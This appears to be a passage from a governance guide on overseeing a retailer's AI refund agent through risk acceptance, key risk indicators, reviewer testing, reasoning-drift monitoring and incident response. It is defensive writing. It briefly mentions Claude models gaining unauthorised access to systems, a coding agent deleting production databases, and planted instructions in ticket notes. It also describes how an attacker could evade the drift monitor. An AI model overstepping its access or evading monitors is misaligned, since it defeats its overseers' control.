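| Independent reviewer | None in this allocation | Risk team before launch; internal audit afterwards |

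PwC makes AI Factory responsible for managing model updates, which otherwise tends to fall to users who can't do it. But the same team builds the system and runs its guardrails, so the main outside check is the person who reads each draft. That suits a system that produces first drafts, but the refund agent issues payments, and nobody reads 10,000 payments a month. The retailer therefore needs separate control owners and a reviewer from outside the team that builds the agent.

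Risk owners have a reason to score their own risks low, which is why Narayanan and Nagaraj require the chief risk officer to countersign the business owner's impact score. Under their formula, an impact score of 10 would give the refund agent a total of 29.6 and put it in the highest tier, which brings the heaviest testing. A score of 9 would reduce the total to 27.2 and put the agent in the middle tier. However, the countersignature covers only impact, so an owner could get a similar reduction by understating autonomy.

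### A test of real ownership

A person named in the risk register owns the risk in practice only if they can see the indicators, have a budget for controls and can stop the agent.

An owner who sees only a quarterly summary will learn of a fraud after it has ended. An owner without a budget can't pay for a better check, so they must either accept the risk or switch the agent off. Similarly, under a US government security control reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, the officials who accept a system's risk must either oversee its budget or take responsibility for the operations it supports.

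Someone has to be able to stop the agent quickly enough to limit the losses. If only a weekly committee could suspend it, the slow fraud of $12,000 a day could cost $84,000 before the committee met, well over the $50,000 limit for a single event. The head of customer service and, at weekends, a duty manager should be able to suspend the agent at once. Restarting it can require more signatures, because a few hours without the agent cost far less than a fraud.

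A contributor to American Banker suggests quickly checking the whole inventory by asking whether the organisation could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. Naming a committee or a department doesn't count.

### Where ownership breaks down

Staff can build an agent in an afternoon without telling anyone. As the American Banker piece argues, a policy against unapproved tools is only an instruction, and the organisation also needs evidence that people follow it. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose preventing an agent from running unless it has a validated entry in the inventory. The retailer's payment system could apply this by issuing credentials only to agents with a named owner. That would keep undeclared agents out of the payment system, but it wouldn't stop an employee from pasting customer records into a personal AI account.

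If customer service, finance and the online marketplace team all use the refund agent, each may assume that another is watching it. One person should own what they share, including the model, the payment limit and the power to stop the agent, while each department owns the risk of its own use. If the marketplace team wants to raise the $200 limit to $500, that person can refuse, because the change would affect the worst case for every department.

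An agent that passes work to another may come to depend on one that its owner did not configure and doesn't know about. IMDA recommends recording every delegation of authority and, as a rule of thumb, never letting people give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. A clerk who can refund $50 shouldn't be able to start an agent that refunds $200. The records make it possible to trace an agent's authority back to a person, but they don't show who is responsible for a fault that arises between two agents.

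The refund agent's owner also can't stop the supplier from updating the rented model, but can ask for notice of changes, logs of the agent's tool calls and credentials restricted to particular tasks. If the supplier won't provide them, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or giving the agent a smaller job, such as one without access to sensitive data.

### What a contract can transfer

A contract can require security measures, guarantee a level of performance, set rules for handling data and make a supplier pay for some losses, but the retailer is still accountable to its customers. IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and the American Banker contributor reports that courts are placing liability on the deploying organisation.

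Suppliers' contracts also cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to the same article. Suppose the retailer pays $3,000 a month for its model, and a faulty update causes $160,000 of wrong refunds. The supplier would owe at most $36,000, and only if the contract made it responsible for the agent's decisions. The retailer would lose at least $124,000. A clause requiring two weeks' notice of updates may be worth more than a higher cap, because the retailer could test the new version before letting it issue refunds.

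### How insurers treated agent losses in 2026

Many insurers moved to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover claims by other people. They exclude bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, in different combinations. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, covering any machine-based system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". That would include the refund agent's model.

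The insurer Berkley had gone further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the Verisk exclusions, and that no leading court case had tested how to interpret them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described AI exclusions as spreading through general liability and professional errors policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, said that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it.

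A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for losses involving it, which insurers call silent coverage. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, lists cyber and property policies among those that may cover business interruption involving AI. But cyber policies are usually written with an attacker in mind. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, and that the industry was debating whether an autonomous system fits the definition of an attacker. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case of PocketOS, a company whose production databases were deleted by a coding agent in April, to show how hard it can be to determine which policy pays. Armilla AI, Munich Re, through aiSure, and AXA XL sell cover for AI failures such as false outputs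 and poor performance.

The general liability exclusions make little difference to the refund agent's wrong refunds, because those are the retailer's own loss, which general liability policies don't normally cover. The exclusions could matter if the agent emailed one customer's address to another and the first customer sued. Fraud through planted instructions involves an attacker, so a cyber or crime policy is more likely to cover it than to cover the agent's own mistakes.

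Even good cover might not be worth buying for losses this small. With a $25,000 deductible, a policy would pay $15,000 of a $40,000 fraud. At a 5% monthly chance of fraud, that averages $750 a month, which is less than a monthly premium of $1,000. Insurance makes more sense for losses the retailer couldn't absorb. The residual score should include no reduction for insurance until an insurer confirms in writing that it covers the particular event.

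### Accept, reduce, transfer or refuse

Once the risk team has reviewed the score, the owner decides whether the retailer will accept the risk, reduce it with more controls or a smaller job for the agent, transfer part of the cost, or refuse to run the agent. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses the same four options for its information systems. It describes acceptance as suitable when reducing a risk would cost more than the risk's potential impact. It is better to compare the cost of a control with the loss it would prevent. A $10,000 control that removes $1,000 of a possible $50,000 loss is poor value, although it costs less than the potential impact.

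US government practice differs on who should accept a system's remaining risk. At CMS, only the chief information officer can accept it, and they can't delegate that responsibility. In a 2025 memo, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to let trained officials accept AI risks "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably the people accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. The memo doesn't replace the existing authorisation process for information systems, so one AI system may need both kinds of approval. A single senior official sees every risk but can't know each system as well as its local owner does. However, if twelve local owners each accepted $4,500 a month, within a $5,000 limit, they would commit the organisation to $54,000 a month without anyone deciding to accept that total, so the chief risk officer should keep a running total.

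The retailer could combine the two approaches by letting the level of residual risk determine who signs. The terms below are illustrative.

| Residual risk | Who may accept it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Within every limit, even on the pessimistic estimate | The risk owner, after the risk team's review | Up to a year |
| Possibly within every limit, but the evidence can't rule out a breach | The risk owner and the chief risk officer | Written conditions; up to 90 days |
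| Over a limit on the best estimate | Nobody, unless the board changes the limit | A written reason and an annual review |
| Breaks the law or an absolute bar | Nobody | The retailer refuses |

These restrictions apply only to accepting a risk. The risk owner can reduce the risk or stop the agent without approval, whatever the risk level. The board must approve any change to a limit because, in the IIA's model, the board determines the organisation's risk appetite. OMB sets similar terms for waivers from its minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency's chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing, can't delegate the decision and must recertify each waiver every year. Without a waiver, the agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply.

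### The acceptance record

An acceptance record should show someone who wasn't involved in the decision what the signatories knew. It holds the score, the evidence, any dissent, the conditions and an expiry date. CMS approvals usually last three years, or until a major change such as a software upgrade. Three years is too long for the refund agent, whose supplier may replace the model several times in that period.

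The retailer's record might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept with restrictions. Signed on 1 February 2027 by the head of customer service and the chief risk officer |
| Score | Inherent risk: $28,000 a month. Residual risk at full volume: $3,600, or $6,800 if the second model shares the agent's weaknesses. Under the restrictions: $1,800 or $3,400 |
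| Not in the score | Slow fraud under the daily ceiling; a faulty model update; wrongful refusals; any payment from insurers |
| Evidence | The second model caught 160 of 200 wrong refunds, most of them altered cases. The daily ceiling held in every test. Staff found 6 wrong decisions in a sample of 2,000 refusals |
| Dissent | The head of complaints opposed the launch: the sample can't rule out a refusal error rate above the limit of 1 in 200, and it doesn't show how the agent treats customers who write poor English |
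| Restrictions | The agent handles at most 10,000 cases a month, half the normal volume, and the daily ceiling falls to $20,000 |
| Test of the checker's independence | By 2 April, the risk team runs the second model on 100 wrong refunds that the agent really made. It must catch at least 73 |
| Other conditions | The fraud manager looks for suspicious groups of accounts twice a week. The risk team samples more refusals, including a separate sample from customers who write poor English |
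| If a condition fails | The restrictions stay until the owner fixes the problem; the agent stops if the approval expires first |
| Expiry | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change |

The independence test uses the agent's own mistakes because altered cases can't show whether the two models fail on the same cases. The pass mark is 73 out of 100 because catching that many puts the low end of the plausible range for the true catch rate at about 63%, just above the 62.5% the retailer needs to stay within its expected-loss limit at full volume. A second model with a true catch rate of 80% would pass about 97% of the time, while one with a rate of 40%, the figure used in the pessimistic estimate, would almost never pass.

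The test would take staff about 500 hours, because they would have to check roughly 10,000 past refunds, at three minutes each, to find 100 errors.

The restrictions make it reasonable to run the agent while that work goes on. At half volume, errors would cost $4,000 a month even if the second model caught none of them. The lower ceiling cuts the expected cost of fraud to $1,000, so the total would be $5,000, exactly at the limit. The ceiling has to fall along with the volume because the agent normally pays out about $13,000 a day at half volume, and a $40,000 ceiling would let a patient fraudster take nearly $27,000 a day unnoticed.

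### The scapegoat objection

A named owner can become a scapegoat. The head of customer service can't read 20,000 cases a month or explain why the model misread one of them, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. If the agent fails, senior managers could blame the person who signed and ignore the budget, deadline or supplier that caused the failure. The American Banker piece shows how easily this could happen when it asks banks whose name should be on the examiner's finding.

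The usual reply is that authority must match responsibility. In the IIA's model, the board delegates responsibility to management, along with the resources to carry it out, but remains ultimately accountable. On this view, the head of customer service answers for the decisions an owner can make, such as setting limits, making sure somebody acts on warnings and deciding whether the agent should keep running. A single misread claim is not a failure of ownership if the controls kept losses within the accepted range.

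The acceptance record can protect the owner from blame as well as expose them to it. If the head of customer service asked for a better check and the finance director refused to pay for it, the record should include both, and the finance director should answer for the result. The owner also has to be free to refuse to sign without damaging their career, and a form can't guarantee that.

Matching authority to responsibility doesn't fully answer the objection, because an owner with a large budget and the power to stop the agent may still be unable to tell that it is going wrong until the harm is done. In that case, approval from someone more senior wouldn't help, and the retailer should give the agent a smaller job that someone can supervise, or not run it.

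## Choosing key risk indicators and setting their thresholds

The head of customer service can suspend the refund agent at any time, but nobody can watch 20,000 cases a month to see when that is necessary. Key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs) condense those cases into a few numbers, each with a threshold that triggers a response. A number without a threshold is easy to ignore. Stelling and colleagues marked down one AI developer because its framework listed "unexpected post-deployment usage patterns" as a risk to track but set no level at which the company would act.

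### Tests of a good indicator

Each indicator should belong to one risk in the register. For example, the number of refunds just under the $200 limit belongs to the entry for slow fraud, and a jump in it is a reason to raise that entry's frequency. The number of cases the agent handles is a poor indicator because it rises and falls with sales and wouldn't change the score of any particular risk.

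The data should come from logs that the agent can't alter. The agent's own summary of a case isn't a suitable source, because an agent that has misread a claim will usually repeat the mistake in its summary. IMDA recommends logs from which nobody can delete a failure, and suggests starting with high-risk activities such as payments and changes to database records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, so the retailer should log every tool call and its result as well as the final decisions.

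An indicator also has to change early enough for staff to act. Losses from the slow fraud would pass the $50,000 limit on a single event in about four days, and losses from a faulty update that makes the agent wrongly pay 10% of its cases would pass it in about nine, so a monthly audit is too slow to catch either in time.

The share of cases that end in a refund would reveal the faulty update much sooner. The agent handles about 670 cases a day and refunds half of them. Chance alone moves the daily share by about 2 percentage points, so an alert set at 56% would give a false alarm about once in three years. The faulty update would push the share to 60% and set off the alert on its first day about 98% of the time. Storms, strikes and holidays make real shares vary more than this, so the retailer should set the alert level from its own past records.

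That alert would probably miss the slow fraud, because 60 extra refunds a day would raise the share to only 54%. An alert on the daily number of refunds between $190 and $200 would work better. If the agent normally pays 10 of these a day, the fraud would raise the count to 70.

The last test is whether anyone can game the indicator. A fraudster who learns about the count can claim $150 each time. The team that built the agent can avoid difficult cases if it chooses which ones to audit, and managers who get a bonus for fewer overturned refusals have a reason to reject complaints. The retailer can pick the audit sample at random, keep its fraud alerts secret and avoid tying anyone's pay to a single indicator.

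### Exposure, failure and control performance

Exposure indicators measure how much the agent does that could cause harm. Failure indicators count what has gone wrong, including attempts that the system blocked. Control indicators measure whether the safeguards work. The retailer needs all three because the same number of wrong refunds can have different causes. Wrong refunds may double because the agent handles twice as many cases, or because the second model has stopped reviewing a quarter of the payments. Only the missed reviews are a fault that somebody has to fix, but either cause may push the loss over the limit.

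The table lists ten indicators for the refund agent.

| Type | Indicator and formula | Data source | What a change means | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Irreversible actions: refunds and emails per 1,000 cases | Payment and email systems | A rise means more actions that staff can't undo | A new confirmation email raises it but adds little risk |
| Exposure | Share paid: refunds ÷ cases, each day | Payment system | A rise may mean the agent has become too generous, a fall too strict | A carrier's strike raises it; errors in opposite directions cancel out |
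| Failure | Blocked out-of-scope tool calls per 1,000 cases | Tool access log | A rise means the agent, or someone manipulating it, is trying things outside its job | It falls to zero if someone widens the agent's permissions |
| Failure | Audited error rate: wrong refunds ÷ refunds audited | Staff check of a random sample | A rise means more wrong payments | Small samples swing by chance, and auditors miss errors too |
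| Failure | Reversals: refusals that staff overturn ÷ refusals | Complaints records | A rise means more wrong refusals | Many customers give up, and nobody complains about a refund they weren't owed |
| Control | Check coverage: payments the second model reviewed ÷ all payments | Payment system | A fall means unchecked payments | Full coverage doesn't show how many errors the model catches |
| Control | Review load: cases sent to staff ÷ cases | Case system | A rise means less time for each case; a fall may mean unusual cases are slipping past the rule for exceptions | A change to the rule moves it overnight |
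| Control | Human override rate: proposals that staff change ÷ proposals they review | Review tool | A low rate may mean rubber-stamping | An accurate agent also produces a low rate |
| Control | Unlogged actions: payments with no entry in the agent's log ÷ payments | Payment system compared with the agent's log | A rise means broken logging, or someone else using the agent's credentials | It finds only actions that another system records |
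| Control | Time to stop: minutes from the order to the last action that goes through | Monthly drill | A rise means larger losses before the agent stops | A planned drill on a weekday is faster than a real stop at night |

A fall in a risk indicator can be more worrying than a rise. If blocked tool calls drop from five per 1,000 cases to none in a single day, someone should compare the agent's permissions with the inventory before treating the drop as an improvement.

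*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests several other measurements for agents that work through many steps. One is detection delay, the time between an error and its discovery. The retailer could calculate this delay for every wrong refund that staff find, to check whether they would notice a slow fraud within four days. Another is how often an agent stores a mistake and then reuses it. For the refund agent, this would be the number of later cases that relied on an incorrect ticket note.

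A dashboard should show the ten numbers separately, because an average can hide a bad reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also keeps its measurements separate and sets a minimum for each critical one. An agent that falls below any minimum doesn't get a profile, however good its average.

### Override rate and response time

Human approval is hard to measure as a control. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, says that factors such as workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps can weaken it, and concludes that human review needs direct testing like any other control. IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, which is how often people reject or change what the agent proposes, and the time they take to respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate fatigue or automation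 bias.

The trouble with the override rate is that it depends on the agent as well as on the reviewer:

Override rate ≈ share of proposals that are wrong × share of those that staff catch

The formula leaves out correct proposals that staff wrongly change. Suppose the refund agent sends staff 900 exceptions a month, each with a proposed decision, and staff change nine of those decisions. That is an override rate of 1%, which at least two very different situations would produce.

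| | Accurate agent, attentive staff | Weaker agent, staff who rubber-stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals in 900 | 10 | 45 |
| Share that staff catch | 90% | 20% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions that go through | 1 | 36 |

A rising override rate could likewise mean that the agent is getting worse, the cases are getting harder, or a new reviewer disagrees with the refund policy.

Response time helps slightly in judging whether clerks read the evidence. If the evidence in a typical exception takes 40 seconds to read and a clerk approves a third of them in under ten seconds, the clerk isn't reading the evidence. But a long time doesn't prove attention, because the clerk may have been on the phone, and clerks who know that someone is timing them can wait before they click. The distribution of times is more useful than the average, especially if it shows whether clerks spend longer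 on large or complicated claims than on easy ones.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, but when overrides are rare, these differences can arise by chance. If each clerk reviews 300 exceptions a month and normally changes 1% of them, an attentive clerk will still change none in about one month out of 20. Four months in a row without an override is a much stronger reason for concern.

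Attacks can also target the people who review an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A sudden rise in the review load can therefore be a warning sign, even while staff keep up with it.

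### Telling an accurate agent from an inattentive reviewer

Seeded errors separate the two explanations. The retailer inserts proposals that it knows to be wrong and counts how many the staff catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls this habituation testing, and requires the system to intercept each planted action so that it can't do any harm. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

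1. The risk team takes real past exceptions and changes the proposed decision to a wrong one, such as paying for a parcel that the customer signed for.
2. It mixes a few of these into the ordinary queue each week, with nothing to mark them.
3. If a clerk approves one, the payment system holds the payment and records a miss.
4. The risk team tells the clerk afterwards and removes the case from the other statistics.

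Ten seeded errors are enough to tell the two situations in the table apart. Staff who catch 90% of errors will find at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time. Staff who catch 20% will find seven or more less than once in 1,000 tests. The catch rate also helps estimate the agent's accuracy, because dividing the number of overrides by it gives the approximate number of wrong proposals. Nine overrides imply about 10 wrong proposals at a 90% catch rate and about 45 at 20%.

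Finer distinctions between catch rates require more planted errors. If staff catch 40 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. As in the tests of the second model, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Staff who know that errors are being planted may also pay more attention. That benefits the retailer only while the planting continues, so a single test before launch isn't enough.

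Reviewers can also be checked without using invented errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. In the rubber-stamping case above, 36 of the 891 approvals are wrong, so an audit of 100 would find about four. If reviewers were attentive, the same audit would usually find none.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes a tougher exercise called "mystery shopping" in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance. Reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. Unlike ordinary seeds, this tests whether reviewers stand by a correct objection. The ICO also expects organisations to log every override with the reason for it, and to write down the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance before they test.

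When staff miss many seeds, the cause is often the job rather than the person. The retailer may be able to fix it by giving each clerk fewer cases, asking for the clerk's decision before showing the agent's proposal, or requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The last two remedies come from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Until the catch rate improves, the retailer should treat the agent as if it worked without approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly puts an agent in a higher autonomy tier if the logs show that people approve by reflex, whatever the software's settings require.

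### Alert levels for the refund agent

Most organisations use two alert levels. An amber alert prompts an investigation, and a red alert also stops the agent or removes some of its powers until the investigation is finished. The main difficulty is setting the levels so that real changes trigger alerts but random variation does not.

With the second model in place, the retailer expects 20 wrong refunds in 20,000 cases a month, an error rate of 0.1%. After an allowance for fraud, its loss limit leaves $3,000 a month for errors. At $80 each, that covers 37.5 wrong refunds, so the highest error rate it can tolerate is about 0.19%. These figures are illustrative and assume the agent runs at full volume.

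Suppose staff audit 2,000 random cases a month. At the normal rate, the sample contains two errors on average, but the number varies. When errors are rare and independent, the chance of finding exactly *k* of them with an average of *m* follows the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

With *m* = 2, the chance of finding five or more is about 5%, and the chance of finding eight or more is about 0.1%. The retailer could therefore set amber at five and red at eight. A healthy agent would trigger a false amber about once in 20 months and a false red about once in 75 years.

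These levels often fail to flag an agent that is at its limit. At the tolerated rate of 0.19%, the sample contains 3.75 errors on average. The chance of five or more is only 32%, so the agent would show green in about two months out of three. The chance of eight or more is 4%.

Lowering the amber threshold to three errors would catch the agent at its limit 72% of the time, but it would also give a false alarm in about one month in three, and staff would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. The sample contains too few errors to tell the two rates apart, so the retailer needs a sample that contains more.

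The most efficient way to find more wrong refunds is to sample only from paid refunds. About half the cases end in a refund, so a sample of 2,000 paid refunds should contain about twice as many wrong refunds as a sample of 2,000 cases. Refusals then need a separate sample, but the limit on wrong refusals requires one anyway. If more wrong refunds are still needed, the sample of refunds can be made larger.

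| Audit | Errors at the normal rate | Amber at | False alarms | Amber fires at the tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cases | 2 | 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 2,000 paid refunds | 4 | 8 | 5% | 48% |
| 8,000 paid refunds | 16 | 23 | 6% | 92% |

Auditing 8,000 refunds every month would take about 400 hours at three minutes each, which would cost more than the errors it is meant to control. The retailer can instead audit 2,000 refunds a month, which takes 100 hours, and combine the results from the last four months. This takes longer to detect a rise in errors, but the delay costs little, since errors by an agent at the tolerated rate cost $1,400 a month more than a normal agent's, or $5,600 over the four months.

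The monthly count is still useful for detecting sudden changes. If the second model began to catch only 40% of the agent's errors, 60 wrong refunds a month would get through, and the monthly sample would contain about 12 of them. An amber threshold of eight errors would be reached in 91% of such months. The retailer should therefore keep both amber thresholds, one on a single month's errors to detect a jump and one on four months' errors to detect a slow decline. A red threshold of 12 errors in one month's sample would give a false alarm about 0.1% of the time.

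Errors with a shared cause arrive in clusters, so false alarms will be more frequent than the Poisson formula predicts, though a cluster is usually worth investigating anyway. Auditors can also miss errors, which is less visible. If they miss one wrong refund in five, the measured rate is only 80% of the true rate, and an agent at its limit would appear to be below it. The risk team can plant known errors in the audit sample to measure how many the auditors miss.

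False alarms also add up across indicators. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% monthly chance of a false amber, at least one will go off in about 40% of months. The response to amber therefore has to be quick, perhaps an hour of one analyst's time. IMDA likewise suggests leaving lower-priority alerts for a scheduled review and reserving a halt for the serious ones. Some events should trigger red the first time they happen, such as a blocked attempt to change a customer's bank details, which the agent should never try to do.

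### Monitoring the agent's reasoning for drift

Indicators based on results can miss a change in how the agent reaches them. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that goes on approving 73% of credit applications but has started to approve them for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit. Their drift monitor compares the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts with the reasoning it wrote during testing. It has four steps:

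1. The team collects written reasoning from test runs that cover routine work, unusual cases and known attacks. It needs at least 500 runs for an agent in the highest risk tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. People read at least 10% of them and confirm that the reasoning is acceptable.
2. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, converts each run. The average of these lists, scaled to a length of 1, is the baseline, **g**.
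3. In live use, the monitor averages the 100 most recent runs in the same way to get **p**.
4. The monitor calculates the cosine distance between the two: D = 1 − (**g** · **p**) ÷ (|**g**| × |**p**|). D is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite ones.

An unchanged agent never gives a distance of exactly 0, so the monitor needs a threshold, δ. Narayanan and Nagaraj set it by resampling the test runs. For an agent with 500 test runs, they draw 500 at random, allowing repeats, to make a simulated baseline, and another 100 to make a simulated live average. They measure the distance between the two, then repeat the procedure 1,000 times. All the runs come from the same tests, so these distances show what chance alone can produce. They choose δ so that only a set share of these distances exceed it, which is 5% in the highest tier, 1% in the middle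 tier and 10% in the lowest.

A distance between δ and 1.5δ raises a soft flag, and a person reads a sample of recent reasoning while the agent keeps running. A distance above 1.5δ raises a hard flag, which takes the agent out of service until it passes its tests again. A soft flag becomes a hard one if nobody resolves it within two days in the highest tier, five in the middle or 14 in the lowest. This way, the frequent false alarms take little work to handle, and the agent is stopped only for large or lasting changes. The refund agent is in the middle tier. If the monitor checked each successive batch of 100 cases, it would make 200 comparisons a month and raise about two false soft flags.

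A common shortcut for calibrating the threshold is to split the 500 test runs into halves and measure the distance between them. This sets the threshold too low, because each half contains 250 runs, while the live average contains only 100 and is therefore noisier. The expected distance grows with the sum of 1 ÷ (size of each sample). That sum is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves, but 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, or 50% more, when all 500 test runs are compared with 100 live runs. In the simulation, the shortcut flagged healthy agents in the highest tier about 90% of the time instead of 5%.

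With only 50 test runs, the same shortcut instead sets the threshold too high, because each half contains just 25 runs and is noisier than the live average. One agent in the lowest tier whose reasoning had clearly changed received only a soft flag this way, but a hard flag when the sample sizes matched.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor only in simulation. With the correct calibration, all ten unchanged agents stayed within bounds, at 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold, and all seven altered agents triggered a hard flag, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The simulation used lists of random numbers in place of agents' written reasoning, and the altered lists differed by a large, fixed amount. The result shows that the arithmetic works, but not that the monitor would detect a real agent gradually becoming too generous.

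The stated reasoning may also be a poor guide to what the model does. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that factors a model never mentions can shape its answers, and they describe the monitor as a proxy that supplements tests of the agent's results. An attacker who knew the baseline could keep the stated reasoning close to it while changing the agent's behaviour. The monitor can also miss rare problems because it averages across cases. If one case in 100 contains a planted instruction, that case will hardly move the live average. The monitor is better suited to detecting changes that affect most cases, such as a new model version, and the retailer should probably add it only after the simpler indicators are working.

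### Measurements from deployed agents

Published data on deployed agents are still scarce, but most organisations appear to rely on people to judge how well their agents work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

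The largest set of measurements comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It includes 998,481 tool calls by agents that the company's customers built on its Claude models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

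Anthropic used Claude to classify these calls because privacy rules kept staff from reading them. In checks on internal data, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls involving a person is probably below 73%. Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Groups of calls that traded cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an activity that can lose money quickly. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it recommends using the scores only to compare actions.

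The company has fuller records for Claude Code, its own coding agent, and they show how oversight changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. The longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

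An organisation tracking only approvals would conclude from these figures that its staff had stopped supervising the agent, while one tracking only interruptions would conclude that they were supervising it more closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* interprets the data as showing that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges another explanation, that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Neither figure shows whether people interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic, which sells agents, also uses these data to argue that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

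People were involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The refund agent's review load is a similar measure, and small differences between agents can change it a lot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability.

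None of these figures can serve as a threshold for the retailer. Nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test results before using them and undo most mistakes. If the refund agent takes five actions per case and pays a refund in half of its cases, refunds alone make up 10% of its actions. That is more than 12 times the share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample, so an alert set at the sample's share would always be on. The retailer has to learn what is normal from its own logs, and three months at half volume would give it about 30,000 cases.

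## Rescoring after changes, incidents and failures in connected agents

When a red alert goes off, the retailer has to stop the loss, find the cause and decide whether the refund agent may run again. Staff will do this faster if they already know who does what and by when.

### Responding to a crossed threshold

One possible sequence for the refund agent looks like this. The time limits are illustrative and run from the alert.

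| Step | Time limit | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | 15 minutes | The payment system, or the duty manager | The agent can read claims and draft decisions but can't pay |
| Pause | 1 hour | Head of customer service, or the duty manager | If the cause is unknown or looks like an attack, the agent stops and staff take its cases |
| Investigate | 2 working days | Risk team, with the builders | They find the cause, the affected cases and any other agent with the same fault |
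| Rescore | 5 working days | Risk team | It retests the controls and compares the new residual risk with the limits |
| Reapprove | 10 working days | Head of customer service and chief risk officer | Both sign a new acceptance record, or the agent stays off |

Removing an agent's permission to make payments stops the direct loss and lets the agent continue some useful work. That isn't enough in an attack, because an agent following a fraudster's instructions could still email customers' addresses to strangers.

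A full pause is expensive because staff have to take over the roughly 670 cases the agent handles each day. At five minutes each, these cases would take 56 hours a day, or seven clerks working full time. A retailer that has let its clerks go will hesitate to pause the agent, so it should arrange cover before launch.

Before the builders change anything, they should copy the logs, the ticket notes and the exact model version, because a hurried fix can destroy the evidence. They also need to search the notes for planted instructions. If the agent restarts with the same notes, it will read those instructions again.

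The first cause that investigators find may not be the only one. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration at an outside company connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Fixing the network alone would not have corrected either fault.

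The agent should restart on a small share of its cases. At a tenth of normal volume, it would handle about 335 cases in five days, few enough for staff to check them all. If three or more end in a wrong refund, the agent stops again. An agent working normally, with the second model working, would fail this test about once in 200 restarts, while one that wrongly paid 2% of its cases would fail 96% of the time.

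Amber alerts need a deadline too. The retailer can copy the drift monitor's rule for the middle tier and turn any amber alert red if nobody has resolved it within five days.

### Calendar reviews and event triggers

If changes happen at random times, a quarterly review finds them an average of 45 days late. A faulty update that made the refund agent wrongly pay refunds in 10% of its cases would cost about $240,000 in that time. A review triggered by the update could take place before the new version paid any refunds.

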